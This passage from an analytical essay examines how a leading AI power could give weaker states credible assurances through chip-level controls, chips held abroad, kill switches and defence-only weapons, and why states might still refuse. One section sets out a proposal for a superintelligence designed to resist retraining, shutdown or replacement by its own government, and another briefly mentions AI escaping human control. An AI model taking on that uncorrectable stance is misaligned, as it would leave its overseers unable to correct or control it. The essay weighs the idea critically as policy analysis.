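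For weaker states, the wording of a rule on what a model must refuse matters as much as the technology that enforces it. A model that refused to help invade Estonia might still help plan how to cut off the country's access to AI or spread mass propaganda during its elections. Estonia would want the rule to cover these too, but a leader would be reluctant to accept a model that refused to help with ordinary sanctions or trade disputes.

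### Limits built into the chips

Chips are easier to count than models, and a government can change them with a software update only if the hardware accepts it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could prove to other states how someone had used the chip, or block uses that broke agreed rules. To change the rules, all or most of the participating states would have to sign the update cryptographically. A new American president could not then remove a limit on his own, so this device deals with changing intentions better than a law that Congress can repeal.

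Other states would have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a secure processor for every chip, and the chip would lock unless both processors gave the same answer. A country in neither bloc could trust the result as long as it believed the blocs were not colluding. Inspectors would also take finished chips apart to look for tampering. If they examined one chip in every thousand and someone had altered 1,000 chips, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them. That should deter large-scale cheating, but a state that wanted to smuggle out a single powerful model might need to compromise only one chip.

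The technology does not exist in finished form, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop. The rules would also be hard to write in terms that a chip can check, because a chip can detect a calculation but not its purpose, and the same calculation may help to design a vaccine or a weapon. The leader could also evade the system by making chips without the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie reply that switching production would give others time to react, and that states could spread the supply chain so that no country could make advanced chips alone. Others might have little time to react if AI had greatly sped up factory construction.

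Hardware controls could even make a weaker state easier to dominate. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in a licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. Kenya's hospitals, for example, could come to depend on chips that the great powers could lock. Kenya would be safer if it held a signing key of its own, but the other keyholders could outvote it if a majority of signatures were enough to change the rules.

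The same hardware could make frontier access more dependable. According to Aarne and Petrie, a leader could put a model on another state's secure chips so that the recipient could use it privately but not extract the weights, and the leader could not take it back. A French ministry with such a copy of Fable 5 could have kept using it after the June order. The ministry would still need the leader's cooperation to get the next model, so the assurance would lose value as models improved.

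Aarne and Petrie also distinguish two kinds of guarantee that these devices could support. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader promises that its AI will not threaten other states, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents, but it can still pull ahead. A balance-of-power guarantee limits the lead itself, through caps on computing power or compulsory sharing of the best models. Leading states would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee. States that are behind may prefer to press for a limit on the lead while they still have leverage, because a promise about today's weapons may not cover what a far richer leader invents in ten years.

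### Chips held abroad, automatic penalties and kill switches

A leader could also give other countries something to destroy if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest that it place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. The leader would keep using them remotely, so it would lose little as long as it kept its promise, but the host could seize or wreck the chips if the leader broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, and it resembles Acheson and Lilienthal's 1946 idea of spreading nuclear plants across several countries.

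Chips are a better deposit than money because they should become more valuable as AI does. But a leader could keep adding chips at home until those abroad were a small part of the total, so the agreement would have to fix the share of chips held abroad rather than the number. A powerful leader might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest answer that it would have to strike the host at the same moment as the country it was attacking, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack elsewhere.

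For most countries, the larger weakness is that the host has to act on someone else's behalf. If the United States kept a third of its chips in Switzerland and then toppled the government of Kenya, the Swiss would have to decide whether to provoke the world's most powerful state over a distant country. De Gaulle similarly doubted that the United States would risk New York to protect Paris, and Switzerland would be a much weaker guarantor. The arrangement protects the host better than anyone else, so weaker states would want the chips spread among many hosts.

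An automatic penalty would leave the host no choice about whether to impose it. In Patell and Guest's example, a switch cuts the power to important military data centres if sensors detect that their owner has launched a first strike. They compare this with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which one participant's complaint started a countdown, after which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council had voted to continue relief. But snapback threatened Iran, and Washington would be far less willing to accept such a mechanism against itself.

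Automatic penalties also invite deception. An enemy could fake evidence of an American strike to shut down American defences. If the system let people overrule a false alarm, the leader might use the same override after a real attack. The leader could also build new data centres that the switch did not reach. A sensor may detect a missile launch but would have difficulty detecting a covert campaign to rig an election, which many weaker states have more reason to fear.

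Forethought proposes that allies supplying the United States with chips demand kill switches on its data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if Washington withdrew their access to frontier AI. The switches would protect against loss of access as well as invasion, and the states that need protecting would control them. But an ally that used its switch would lose the models its own economy ran on and might face retaliation, so Washington might doubt that Japan, for example, would destroy data centres over the loss of a few models.

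Aarne and Petrie describe a milder version, in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing power through an operating licence. They do not expect states to use this veto regularly, but think it would give those that were behind a way to negotiate. An ally's threat would be easier to believe if it could also use the licence to slow some of the chips for a week, because it could then match its response to the offence. But the leader would have a strong reason to look for a way round the licence, and could use its own AI to search for one. Allies could not test the whole system without shutting it down, so they might not find out that it had stopped working until they needed it.

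### Weapons that can only defend

Most of these devices punish a leader after it attacks. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that would prevent their owner from attacking with them. A missile could be built not to launch until its sensors detected an enemy attack. A simpler limit could disable a missile when it entered another country's airspace. Patell and Guest think the simpler limit is easier to agree on and harder to fool, because the weapon only has to determine its own location.

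Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states fear one another less when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when defence has the advantage. *Coercive Cooperation* claims that AI could bring about both conditions by designing very large numbers of tightly limited weapons and the means to verify those limits. It responds that readers who find this implausible often assume superintelligent AI could do almost anything except make defence work. That response is reasonable as a point about the technology, but it does not show that a government would let foreigners inspect its weapons closely enough to confirm the limits.

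Aarne and Petrie suggest that AI-controlled drones could learn to refuse offensive missions, but they count this among the most speculative ideas in their report. Other states would also have to check the rest of the leader's arsenal. If half of its weapons could only defend, the leader could attack with the other half while the defensive ones protected it from retaliation.

If the leader's whole arsenal were defensive, Kenya would benefit as much as China, and no other government would have to take a risk for Kenya's sake. Allies might be less pleased, because a missile that shut down over Russian territory could not strike Russia in defence of Estonia. An assurance strong enough to satisfy Moscow could therefore weaken the guarantee Estonia relied on. The leader could still defend Estonia by shooting down missiles and drones over Estonian territory, if the limits allowed it to operate there.

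### An AI that refuses to subjugate other states

Forethought also proposes a way to bind the leader permanently. A country that develops superintelligence would design it to refuse any request to crush the middle powers. The leader could still grow richer than everyone else, but it could not attack those countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In Forethought's optimistic case, the United States does not particularly want to rule other countries, so it would give up little, and in return others would trade with it and leave its data centres alone.

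This differs from an ordinary rule in a model specification because the leader must be unable to undo it. The rule would have to hold even if American officials tried to retrain the AI, shut it down, build a stronger one without the rule, change the law or send troops to destroy the data centres. Forethought admits that the AI would then have to permanently hold real political and military power, and that Americans might find the idea insane.

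Other governments could not verify such an arrangement just by checking the AI's training. They would also have to judge whether the AI would win a struggle against the American state and any rival AI systems, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. Forethought expects the leader to hand over control gradually, with no clear moment after which people could no longer take it back. During the handover, a weaker state would not know whether the promise was binding yet.

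The proposal directly addresses a change of government, because a new president would inherit an AI that he could not order to attack. But everyone would have to trust the AI instead. If the designers had misunderstood the system or written the rule badly, no government could correct it, and Japan might reasonably prefer an American president it could negotiate with. Who benefits would again depend on the wording. Forethought is thinking mainly of liberal democracies with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, so Kenya would have to make sure that the AI refused to crush Kenya too. Forethought also mentions a version in which the AI would guarantee other countries equal access to frontier models, which would keep them from falling so far behind.

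### How the devices compare

The entries below assume that engineers can make each device work, which is a large assumption for hardware limits, defence-only weapons, automatic penalties and an AI that refuses.

| Device | Can others verify it? | Does it survive a power shift? | Does it survive new leadership? | Can the leader undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The words, but not the intention | Poorly, because others lose the means to punish | Only if the new leader values its reputation | Yes, at once |
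| Legislative check | Mostly, except for secret programmes | Partly, if the legislature keeps its independence | Partly, if the legislature disagrees with the new leader | Yes, by repeal or evasion |
| Sovereignty rules in model specifications | The text, but the behaviour only poorly | Only if every powerful model has them | No | Yes, by retraining |
| Hardware limits | Possibly, with joint design and inspection | Until the leader has enough unrestricted chips | Yes, if other states must sign any change | Slowly, by making other chips |
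| Chips held abroad | Yes | Only if the share stays large and the host can act | Yes, while the host holds them | By force, or by building more at home |
| Defence-only weapons | With difficulty, since inspectors must see the whole arsenal | Yes, if the leader has no other weapons | Yes, if no one can remove the limits | By building other weapons |
| Automatic penalties | With difficulty, since the trigger must resist deception | Only if the penalty still exceeds the gain | Yes, if there is no override | By building systems outside their reach |
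| Allied power to disable data centres | Partly, since a full test means a shutdown | Until the leader can block it | Yes | By protecting or hiding data centres |
| AI that refuses to subjugate others | Hardly at all | Yes, if it is truly binding | Yes, if it is truly binding | No, if it is truly binding |

Patell and Guest recommend combining several weak measures. How much this helps depends on whether the measures would fail together. If three measures each had a 30 percent chance of failing and failed independently, all three would fail only 2.7 percent of the time. But a president who was ready to break a pledge would probably also order the model specification rewritten and press a friendly Congress to change the law. If one election could defeat all three, the chance that they all failed would be close to 30 percent. A law, a stock of chips in several foreign countries and hardware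 rules that need foreign signatures would make a better combination, because different people would have to give way for all three to fail.

A leader could pass laws and move chips abroad within a few years, but the other assurances need technology that may arrive only after its lead has become very large. By then, the leader might have little reason to provide them. A weaker state would therefore do better to ask for the available assurances before it closes its own AI programme, and to close the programme in stages as the leader provides the rest.

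States also differ in how long they need an assurance to last. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up eventually may need protection only until then. For China, chips held abroad might be enough if they protected it for ten years. But a country that had dismantled its laboratories under a settlement would need the assurance to last indefinitely.

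## Why might weaker states refuse a good offer?

Suppose an AI leader offers Japan access to frontier AI, a promise of defence and money for data centres if Japan stops training large models. On the day it signs, Japan would be richer and no less safe. Its government could still turn the offer down. It might doubt how the leader will behave in later years, though stronger assurances could ease that doubt. Or the government might want something the leader has not offered, such as an equal say in how the technology develops.

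### Would one concession lead to another?

In October 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for land near Leningrad, several islands in the Gulf of Finland and a lease on the port of Hanko. In return it offered about twice as much land, though that land was farther north and less valuable. Finnish leaders suspected that more demands would follow, and they refused. The Soviet army invaded on 30 November. By March Finland had lost about 25,000 soldiers and a tenth of its territory, but it kept its independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next summer.

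*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses the Finnish crisis to explain why strong states often fail when they threaten weak ones. A state that gives in gets a reputation for doing so, which may bring further demands. The stronger state can make up for this by offering more or asking for less. But Sechser argues that its own strength makes it likely to underestimate the damage to the weaker state's reputation, so it offers too little. If South Korea would lose 10 by closing its AI programme, and expected to lose another 8 to later demands, the leader would have to offer at least 18. An offer of 12 would look generous to a leader that thought only about the programme, but it would leave South Korea 6 worse off.

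*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state threatened force and explicitly demanded a material change from another, such as giving up land or reversing a policy. The target complied fully in 87 of them, or 41 percent. Threats succeeded 36 percent of the time when the threatening state had the larger military budget and 60 percent when it did not. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in 6 of their 33 threats against non-nuclear states.

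These are simple comparisons, as Sechser warns, and they don't show that strength causes failure. Strong states may demand more than weak ones do. The data also leave out governments that gave way before anyone explicitly threatened them, which may be how strong states usually get what they want. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) find a 30 percent success rate for nuclear compellence and expect a large nuclear advantage to help in some crises.

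A settlement would also be gentler than a threat of invasion, provided the leader left alone the states that refused it. But if the leader would withdraw models that a refusing country already relied on, it would be making a threat, even if it called the document a settlement.

Offering more money may not be the best way to ease a weaker state's fear of further demands. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, found that states succeeded more often when something constrained their ability to issue new challenges later. It might therefore be cheaper for an AI leader to win Japan's agreement by accepting a limit it could not remove alone than by raising its payment.

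Some weak states refuse a demand because it endangers them. *Coercion, Survival, and War* bases this argument on thirty crises between the United States and weak states since the Second World War. A settlement that left borders and governments alone should not raise this fear. But the book also suggests that Washington knowingly made such demands to lower the diplomatic and political costs of going to war. A weaker state would therefore have to consider whether the AI leader wanted it to accept.

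### Why strength makes promises harder to believe

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that a state may refuse even if it doesn't care about its reputation. If it expects more demands whatever it does, it gains nothing by yielding and may as well keep what it has for now.

They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imagined crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus, and threatened to challenge American forces in the area if the United States refused. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands, while the rest read that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

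On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority lowered respondents' belief in China's assurance by about 0.2 points but raised their belief in its threat by at least 0.4. On balance, this made them less willing to resist. When China had kept its agreement with Vietnam, belief in its assurance rose by about 0.35 points, belief in its threat hardly changed, and respondents were about 13 percent less willing to resist.

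The benefit of strength in the experiment may not carry over to an AI leader. The median respondent thought China "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat more believable. Cebul and colleagues point out that when a threat is already believable, more power may mainly increase doubts about the assurance. Few governments would doubt that a dominant AI leader could punish them. The experiment is only a rough guide to a settlement, because China offered the United States nothing except peace and the respondents were not officials.

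Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this problem the assurance dilemma. When a state makes its threat more believable, its assurance that it will hold back if the other side complies becomes less believable. The introduction to Pauly's 2025 book, *When Do Threats Work?*, reports that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. It also finds thirteen times as many threats as such assurances in US national security strategies published since 1987.

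Pauly used archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings to study attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Iraq destroyed its programme after the 1991 Gulf War, but Saddam came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. He told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. South Africa expected no relief for signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because other governments were also punishing it for apartheid.

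Saddam and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya both made concessions after learning how much their opponents already knew about their secret programmes. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, takes this as evidence that they worried less about looking weak than about suffering for revealing something new. A country with a secret military AI programme would have the same worry about letting in an AI leader's inspectors. The AI leader could reduce that worry by showing the country's government beforehand what it had already discovered.

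Libya and Iran found assurances believable enough to reach agreements, but those assurances did not protect either government. Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after long efforts by the United States and Britain to reassure him, and eight years later their aircraft helped to overthrow him. Iran accepted limits in 2015, after the Obama administration had separated its nuclear demands from those about missiles and foreign policy. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and by February 2026 the two countries were at war.

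These were hostile relationships, so allies would probably need less reassurance. A threat can also work for a time without an assurance. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 because it feared an American attack, though it continued some in secret. But an ally would still have to worry if the leader used the same punishment to enforce many demands. If the leader could withdraw its models over taxes, content rules or purchases of Chinese chips, Japan could close its laboratories and still lose access to the models.

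### Why a permanent deal may take longer to reach

Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, because a state that cheats loses many years of cooperation. But states also bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. In his model, two states both want an agreement but prefer different ones. Each may hold out in the hope that the other will give way first, even though the delay harms it.

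Suppose that Japan loses 5 units of benefit by waiting a year, but has a 20 percent chance of getting better terms, worth 1 extra unit for each year the settlement lasts. If the settlement lasts ten years, Japan gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average from waiting, which is less than it loses, so it should sign now. If the settlement lasts a hundred years, the average gain is 20 units and Japan should hold out. Governments usually care less about distant years, which would reduce the gain from the longer settlement, but Japan would still have more reason to hold out over a permanent deal than a short one.

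A growing lead makes holding out less worthwhile for weaker states, because it reduces leverage such as Dutch control of lithography machines. Only a state whose leverage will last can delay for long without weakening its bargaining position.

An expiry date would give states less reason to fight over the terms, but a state that has closed its laboratories needs an assurance that does not expire. The leader could make its assurances permanent and renegotiate payments and access every five years. It could also promise early signatories any better terms it later gave to others, so that Japan would lose nothing by signing first. But the leader would then have to extend every concession to all its partners, which would make it less willing to concede anything.

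### What money may not buy

In September 1958 France asked its African territories to vote on joining a new French Community. France would control their defence and foreign policy and keep providing aid. A territory that voted no would become independent at once, without French help. Sékou Touré, the leader of Guinea, told de Gaulle that his people preferred poverty in freedom to riches in slavery, and about 95 percent of voters rejected the offer. France quickly withdrew its officials and its aid. The other territories accepted, but most had become independent by the end of 1960.

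Touré objected to French control, so a larger payment would not have met his objection and might have looked like an attempt to buy the country. Pressure can also backfire. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found in survey experiments that coercion can make people more determined to resist, and they have suggestive evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation are the reasons. A leader that threatened to cut off Indian hospitals unless India signed might therefore strengthen the opposition there. The experiments don't show how people would respond to a polite offer made without a threat.

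Some governments also care about their rank. France might object to rules that let only one country train frontier models, even if France had no plans to train one. The leader could offer France a vote on those rules or a place in the leading research programme. Either would probably matter more to France than extra money, but the leader would lose some control.

Domestic politics can block an agreement even when a country's leaders want it. In 1994 Norway's government and main business organisations supported joining the European Union, but 52 percent of voters rejected it. Opposition was strong in farming and fishing districts, where many people expected to lose control of their livelihoods. An AI settlement could give millions of patients and taxpayers a small benefit each, while engineers, AI companies and the armed forces would know exactly what they had lost. The AI leader could compensate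 these groups, though its opponents would probably call the payments bribes.

Norway's refusal to join the European Union left it less independent than many of its voters may have hoped. It takes part in the single market through a separate agreement, so it adopts many of the Union's rules without voting on them. A state that refused an AI settlement but kept buying the leader's models could end up in a similar position.

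### Sharing the leader's accidents

A government might trust the leader's intentions but doubt that the leader can control its own AI. Under a settlement, other countries' banks, hospitals and power grids could depend on a few models, and one mistake could affect all of them at once. Ordinary software has already caused failures like this. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. China largely escaped because few of its companies used the product.

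Even a small yearly risk adds up if a settlement is permanent. If the leader had a 2 percent chance of a serious failure each year, the chance of at least one failure in thirty years would be about 45 percent (1 − 0.98³⁰). A weaker state that had closed its own laboratories might also lack the engineers to find the fault or run its services without the leader's help.

Refusing would protect Kenya only from failures that spread through the leader's customers. If the leader's AI escaped human control, a danger that Rendall and colleagues describe, Kenya could suffer whether or not it had signed. If it refused, it might also end up using an old open model with weaker safeguards. A settlement could make an accident less likely if it ended a race in which the leader was neglecting safety. So Kenya would do better to bargain over the terms, asking for safety test results and the right to run essential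 services on a second system.

### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. Two days after the test, President Johnson promised American support to non-nuclear states that faced nuclear blackmail. India wanted something more definite. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri raised the idea of protection by the nuclear powers in London that December. He also allowed Indian scientists to study an underground nuclear explosion, officially for peaceful purposes.

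India did not want to join an alliance, so it looked for a guarantee that both the United States and the Soviet Union would support. In 1967 Shastri's successor, Indira Gandhi, sent her secretary L. K. Jha and the head of the atomic energy commission, Vikram Sarabhai, to several capitals to ask for one. They came back without a binding commitment. The Security Council pledge of June 1968 fell well short of one, and India abstained from the vote.

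India also objected to the treaty's unequal terms. The treaty recognised as nuclear powers only the states that had tested a bomb before 1 January 1967, a group that included China but not India. Members without weapons had to renounce them and admit inspectors, while those with weapons promised only to negotiate about disarmament. India's negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, compared this to apartheid. Gandhi told parliament in April 1968 that India might lose foreign aid if it refused to sign, but India stayed out.

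Refusing to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did India little harm at first. The larger penalties followed its nuclear test in May 1974. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, ended its nuclear cooperation, and the United States stopped supplying fuel because of a law it passed in 1978. Exporters tightened their controls, which held back India's nuclear power programme for decades. Pakistan had begun its own weapons programme in 1972 and sped it up after the Indian test, so India also came to face a nuclear-armed neighbour. In 2008 the exporting countries agreed to trade with India although it had never signed the treaty.

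A firm guarantee might not have changed India's decision. It would have addressed the fear of China, but the treaty would still have been unequal, and the guarantee might have looked like the alliance India did not want. An AI settlement could provoke both objections if it let the leader keep training large models and forbade everyone else to. India could afford to wait 34 years for better terms partly because its bomb was still a deterrent after other countries built better ones, whereas an AI model from 2026 would probably be much less useful in 2060.

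### The Soviet bloc and Marshall aid

On 5 June 1947 the American secretary of state, George Marshall, offered money to rebuild Europe and did not exclude the Soviet Union. Later that month the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, went to Paris with a large team of advisers to discuss the offer with Britain and France. Scott Parrish and Mikhail Narinsky's *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (1994) uses Soviet archives to argue that Moscow at first seriously considered taking part.

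Molotov wanted each country to submit its own list of needs. Britain and France wanted a joint programme that would require governments to disclose their resources and coordinate their plans. Moscow feared that this would let the Americans influence the economies of Eastern Europe and pull those countries out of its control. It also feared a revival of German industry without the reparations it expected. Molotov left the talks on 2 July, complaining of interference in other countries' affairs. He had similar objections to the Baruch Plan.

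The Soviet fears were reasonable. American planners had designed the offer so that Eastern European countries would have to either loosen their economic ties to Moscow or exclude themselves. Many officials in Washington hoped that the Soviet Union would refuse, because Congress was unlikely to pay for Soviet recovery.

Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted Marshall Plan money. The Czechoslovak government, which had a Communist prime minister, voted unanimously to attend the Paris conference on the plan. Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow on 9 July 1947 and told them that attending would be an unfriendly act towards the Soviet Union. They withdrew the next day. The foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, said afterwards that he had gone to Moscow as the minister of a sovereign state and come back as Stalin's lackey. Poland refused too, and Finland stayed away to avoid a quarrel with the Soviet Union.

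Western Europe received about $13 billion in Marshall Plan aid over the next four years. Austria accepted the aid, and by 1989 its income per head was about twice Czechoslovakia's, although the two had been similar before the war. Central planning explains much more of that gap than the lost aid does. Czechs and Poles lost both the aid and their freedom to choose. Moscow also gave up American money, but it kept control of Eastern Europe for four decades, which it valued more.

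A nuclear-armed rival could use the same kind of pressure to block an AI settlement. If Washington made a generous offer to Laos or Pakistan, Beijing might warn them that it would consider accepting a hostile act. If China were the AI leader, it could have the same trouble with Mexico. Besides making an offer that benefits the weaker state, the AI leader would have to protect that state from the rival's retaliation or persuade the rival to tolerate the deal.

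### Why most states would probably sign

India's refusal was unusual. About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of them gave up little because they had no realistic prospect of building a bomb. A ban on training frontier models would likewise hurt Kenya only in the distant future, while its clinics would benefit from better diagnosis immediately. A government that discounts the future by 10 percent a year counts a loss of 100 in twenty years as about 15 today, so it would sign for a benefit of 20 now.

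Urgent needs can make even a large country accept terms it dislikes. Britain was nearly out of dollars at the end of 1945 and agreed to borrow $3.75 billion from the United States. The loan required Britain to make sterling freely convertible into dollars. When it did so in July 1947, its reserves drained so fast that it had to suspend convertibility after five weeks. British ministers had known the condition was dangerous, but they saw no other way to pay for imports.

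States also sign because they fear exclusion. Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that powerful states can sometimes make others join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than before, by going ahead without them. Suppose Mexico's position is worth 100 today, would fall to 80 if its competitors joined an AI settlement without it, and would fall to 90 if it joined too. Mexico would sign, although it would have preferred that nobody did. Gruber applied this reasoning to Mexico's decision to seek free trade with the United States after Canada had done so. The Mexican government may also have wanted free trade for its own reasons, so the case does not prove that fear of exclusion drove the decision.

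Wide membership would therefore be poor evidence that states approved of a settlement. A state consents when it accepts terms it could refuse without serious harm, and acquiesces when it accepts because refusing would hurt too much. A refusal can also be acquiescence, as Czechoslovakia's was in 1947. A state that has only acquiesced has more reason to evade the rules and to leave when it can. The leader would have to keep monitoring and pressing it, which would confirm the fears that had made it reluctant.

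The leader could find out which governments consented willingly by letting those that refused keep their existing access and buy older models at ordinary prices. A government that still signed would probably want what the settlement added. But the leader would have to give up the threat of cutting off access, which governments have taken more seriously since June 2026, and some states that would have signed out of fear would stay out.

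## Could weaker states bargain together, or would the leader divide them?

A government that would sign the leader's settlement only because it feared losing access to the leader's models might get better terms if others refused with it. But if the others then signed, it would have annoyed the leader without getting better terms. So its best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

In an invented example, five countries each supply something the leader needs for its AI. If at least four of them hold together, each country that held out gets terms worth 5. A country that makes a separate deal gets 3 whatever the others do, and one that holds out in a failed coalition gets 1. If P is the chance that the coalition succeeds with a country inside it, that country holds out only if

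5P + (1 − P) ≥ 3,

so it has to think success at least 50 percent likely.

If the country stays in, the coalition needs at least three of the other four to hold out too. If each of them does so independently with probability q, the coalition succeeds with probability P = 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴. When q is 0.8, P is about 82 percent and the country holds out. When q is 0.6, P falls to about 48 percent and the country makes a separate deal, even though all five would get more by staying together.

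The leader can break up such a coalition with a small concession to one member. If it raises its offer to one country from 3 to 4, that country will refuse only if it thinks the coalition is at least 75 percent likely to succeed. If each country thinks each of the others has a 70 percent chance of holding out, success looks about 65 percent likely, which is enough to refuse an offer of 3 but not an offer of 4. Once the favoured country signs, the coalition needs all four remaining countries to hold out. Each sees only a 34 percent chance (0.7³) that the other three will, so they all sign for 3. If the leader gives up as much as the recipients gain, it gives up 16 in total instead of 25.

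Latin American debtors faced a similar problem in 1984. Eleven governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, that June to demand easier terms, and their creditors feared that they would form a cartel and jointly stop paying. In September the banks agreed to a long rescheduling for Mexico at lower interest rates, which left it with little reason to join a default. No cartel formed. The offer to Mexico was probably not the only reason, because the debtors also differed in how much they owed and how urgently they needed new loans. Peru limited its payments on its own in 1985, and the International Monetary Fund declared it ineligible for further loans the next year.

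A coalition can make holding out less risky. If its members agreed to compensate one another for failure, so that failure left each with 2 instead of 1, each would need to think success only 33 percent likely to justify holding out. They could also sign a pact that took effect once four had joined, and until then each could still take the separate deal. The leader could respond with an offer that expired the following week.

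Real suppliers are much less equal than the five in the example. The Netherlands could stop deliveries of the most advanced lithography machines without anyone's help, and would want partners mainly to spread the retaliation across more countries. Kenya could hold out for years without any noticeable effect on the leader.

### What the leader could not quickly replace

A large market share gives a supplier leverage only while customers cannot buy elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that the power of a chokepoint depends on customers' inventories, the cost of switching, and the time they need to approve a new supplier or build new capacity.

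Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each part of the AI supply chain is. Besides ASML's lithography machines and Taiwan's logic chips, the chokepoints include advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a working AI processor. TSMC does about 90 percent of this packaging. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

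The replacement times below are rough estimates for an American leader at today's pace of building.

| What the leader needs | Main suppliers | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | Netherlands, with German optics | Ten years or more |
| Advanced logic chips | Taiwan | About four years for one factory, perhaps ten for the full volume |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Three to five years |
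| Specialised chip materials | Japan | Two to five years |
| Energy and data-centre sites abroad | Gulf states, Nordic countries, Kazakhstan | One or two years if another country will host them, about five at home |
| Foreign markets | Europe, India, Japan | No fixed time, since the loss is income |

The estimate for lithography is based on ASML's history. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about four years to go from construction to volume production. Memory would be quicker to replace because the American company Micron already makes it.

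The leverage that materials give varies a lot. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea. Within about two years, Korean companies found other sources for most of their hydrogen fluoride, but they still bought most of their photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, from Japan. China has the strongest position in minerals, with 99 percent of primary gallium production and 90 percent of rare-earth processing, according to Akimitsu. A coalition of middle powers could use that leverage against the United States only if China joined, and if China were the AI leader, it would not need to buy these minerals from anyone.

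Akimitsu points out that raising the price of such a mineral would achieve little, because it is a tiny part of a chip's cost. If gallium accounted for a thousandth of that cost, a tenfold price rise would make the chip less than 1 percent more expensive. To exert pressure, the supplier would have to stop selling altogether, which is much more hostile.

Energy is scarce in the United States because a new generator typically waits about five years for a grid connection. A country with spare power can therefore save an American company years of waiting. But many countries want data centres, so a host that asks for too much may lose the project to a neighbour. The host has more leverage once the leader has built the data centre, because it could cut the power or seize the chips.

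Weaker states have the leverage over deployment that Schwab and colleagues describe because they control access to their own markets. Europe could keep American companies out of a large market, and those companies would lobby Washington to settle. But European firms would lose the models they relied on.

Suppliers also depend on the leader. ASML's machines use light sources built in San Diego, so Washington could probably halt Dutch production about as effectively as the Dutch could halt American deliveries. Marks argues in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that the United States and China both still rely on supplies that others hold, and that no state can control every chokepoint. That is a fair reply to the political scientist Michael Beckley, who sees American control of supply chains as a sign of American power. But a coalition gains leverage only if a cut-off would hurt the leader more than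 the leader's retaliation would hurt the coalition.

All this leverage shrinks as the lead grows. By Segal's figures, the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China. If American supply stopped and China's stock doubled every year, China would catch up in about 2.3 years, before the United States could replace most of the lost supply. With a twentyfold American lead, catching up would take about 4.3 years, and the United States might have new factories by then.

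AI could also shorten the time the leader needs to replace a supplier. If a new lithography machine took six years of engineering and four of construction and testing, AI that did the engineering five times faster would cut the total from ten years to 5.2. The supplier may therefore get its best terms several years before the leader can do without it.

### Carney's speech and the plans for a coalition

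Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, urged middle powers to act together in a speech at Davos on 20 January 2026. He warned that countries negotiating alone with a dominant power bargain from a weak position and compete with each other to be the most accommodating. The European Council on Foreign Relations thought his advice was especially relevant to AI.

Four days after the speech, President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a trade deal with China. Canada had just agreed to admit some Chinese electric cars at a lower tariff in return for relief for its farm exports. Carney replied that Canada had no intention of seeking a free-trade agreement with Beijing. Trump had threatened only Canada, so the other governments in Carney's audience lost nothing by keeping quiet.

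The European Council on Foreign Relations proposed a club of the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would research new approaches to AI together, share computing power, and offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese systems. The club would leave regulation until later, because most of these governments care more about innovation. But by November, every proposed member outside the EU except Canada had signed the second Pax Silica declaration. They could still join a club of their own, but Washington would have more chances to object.

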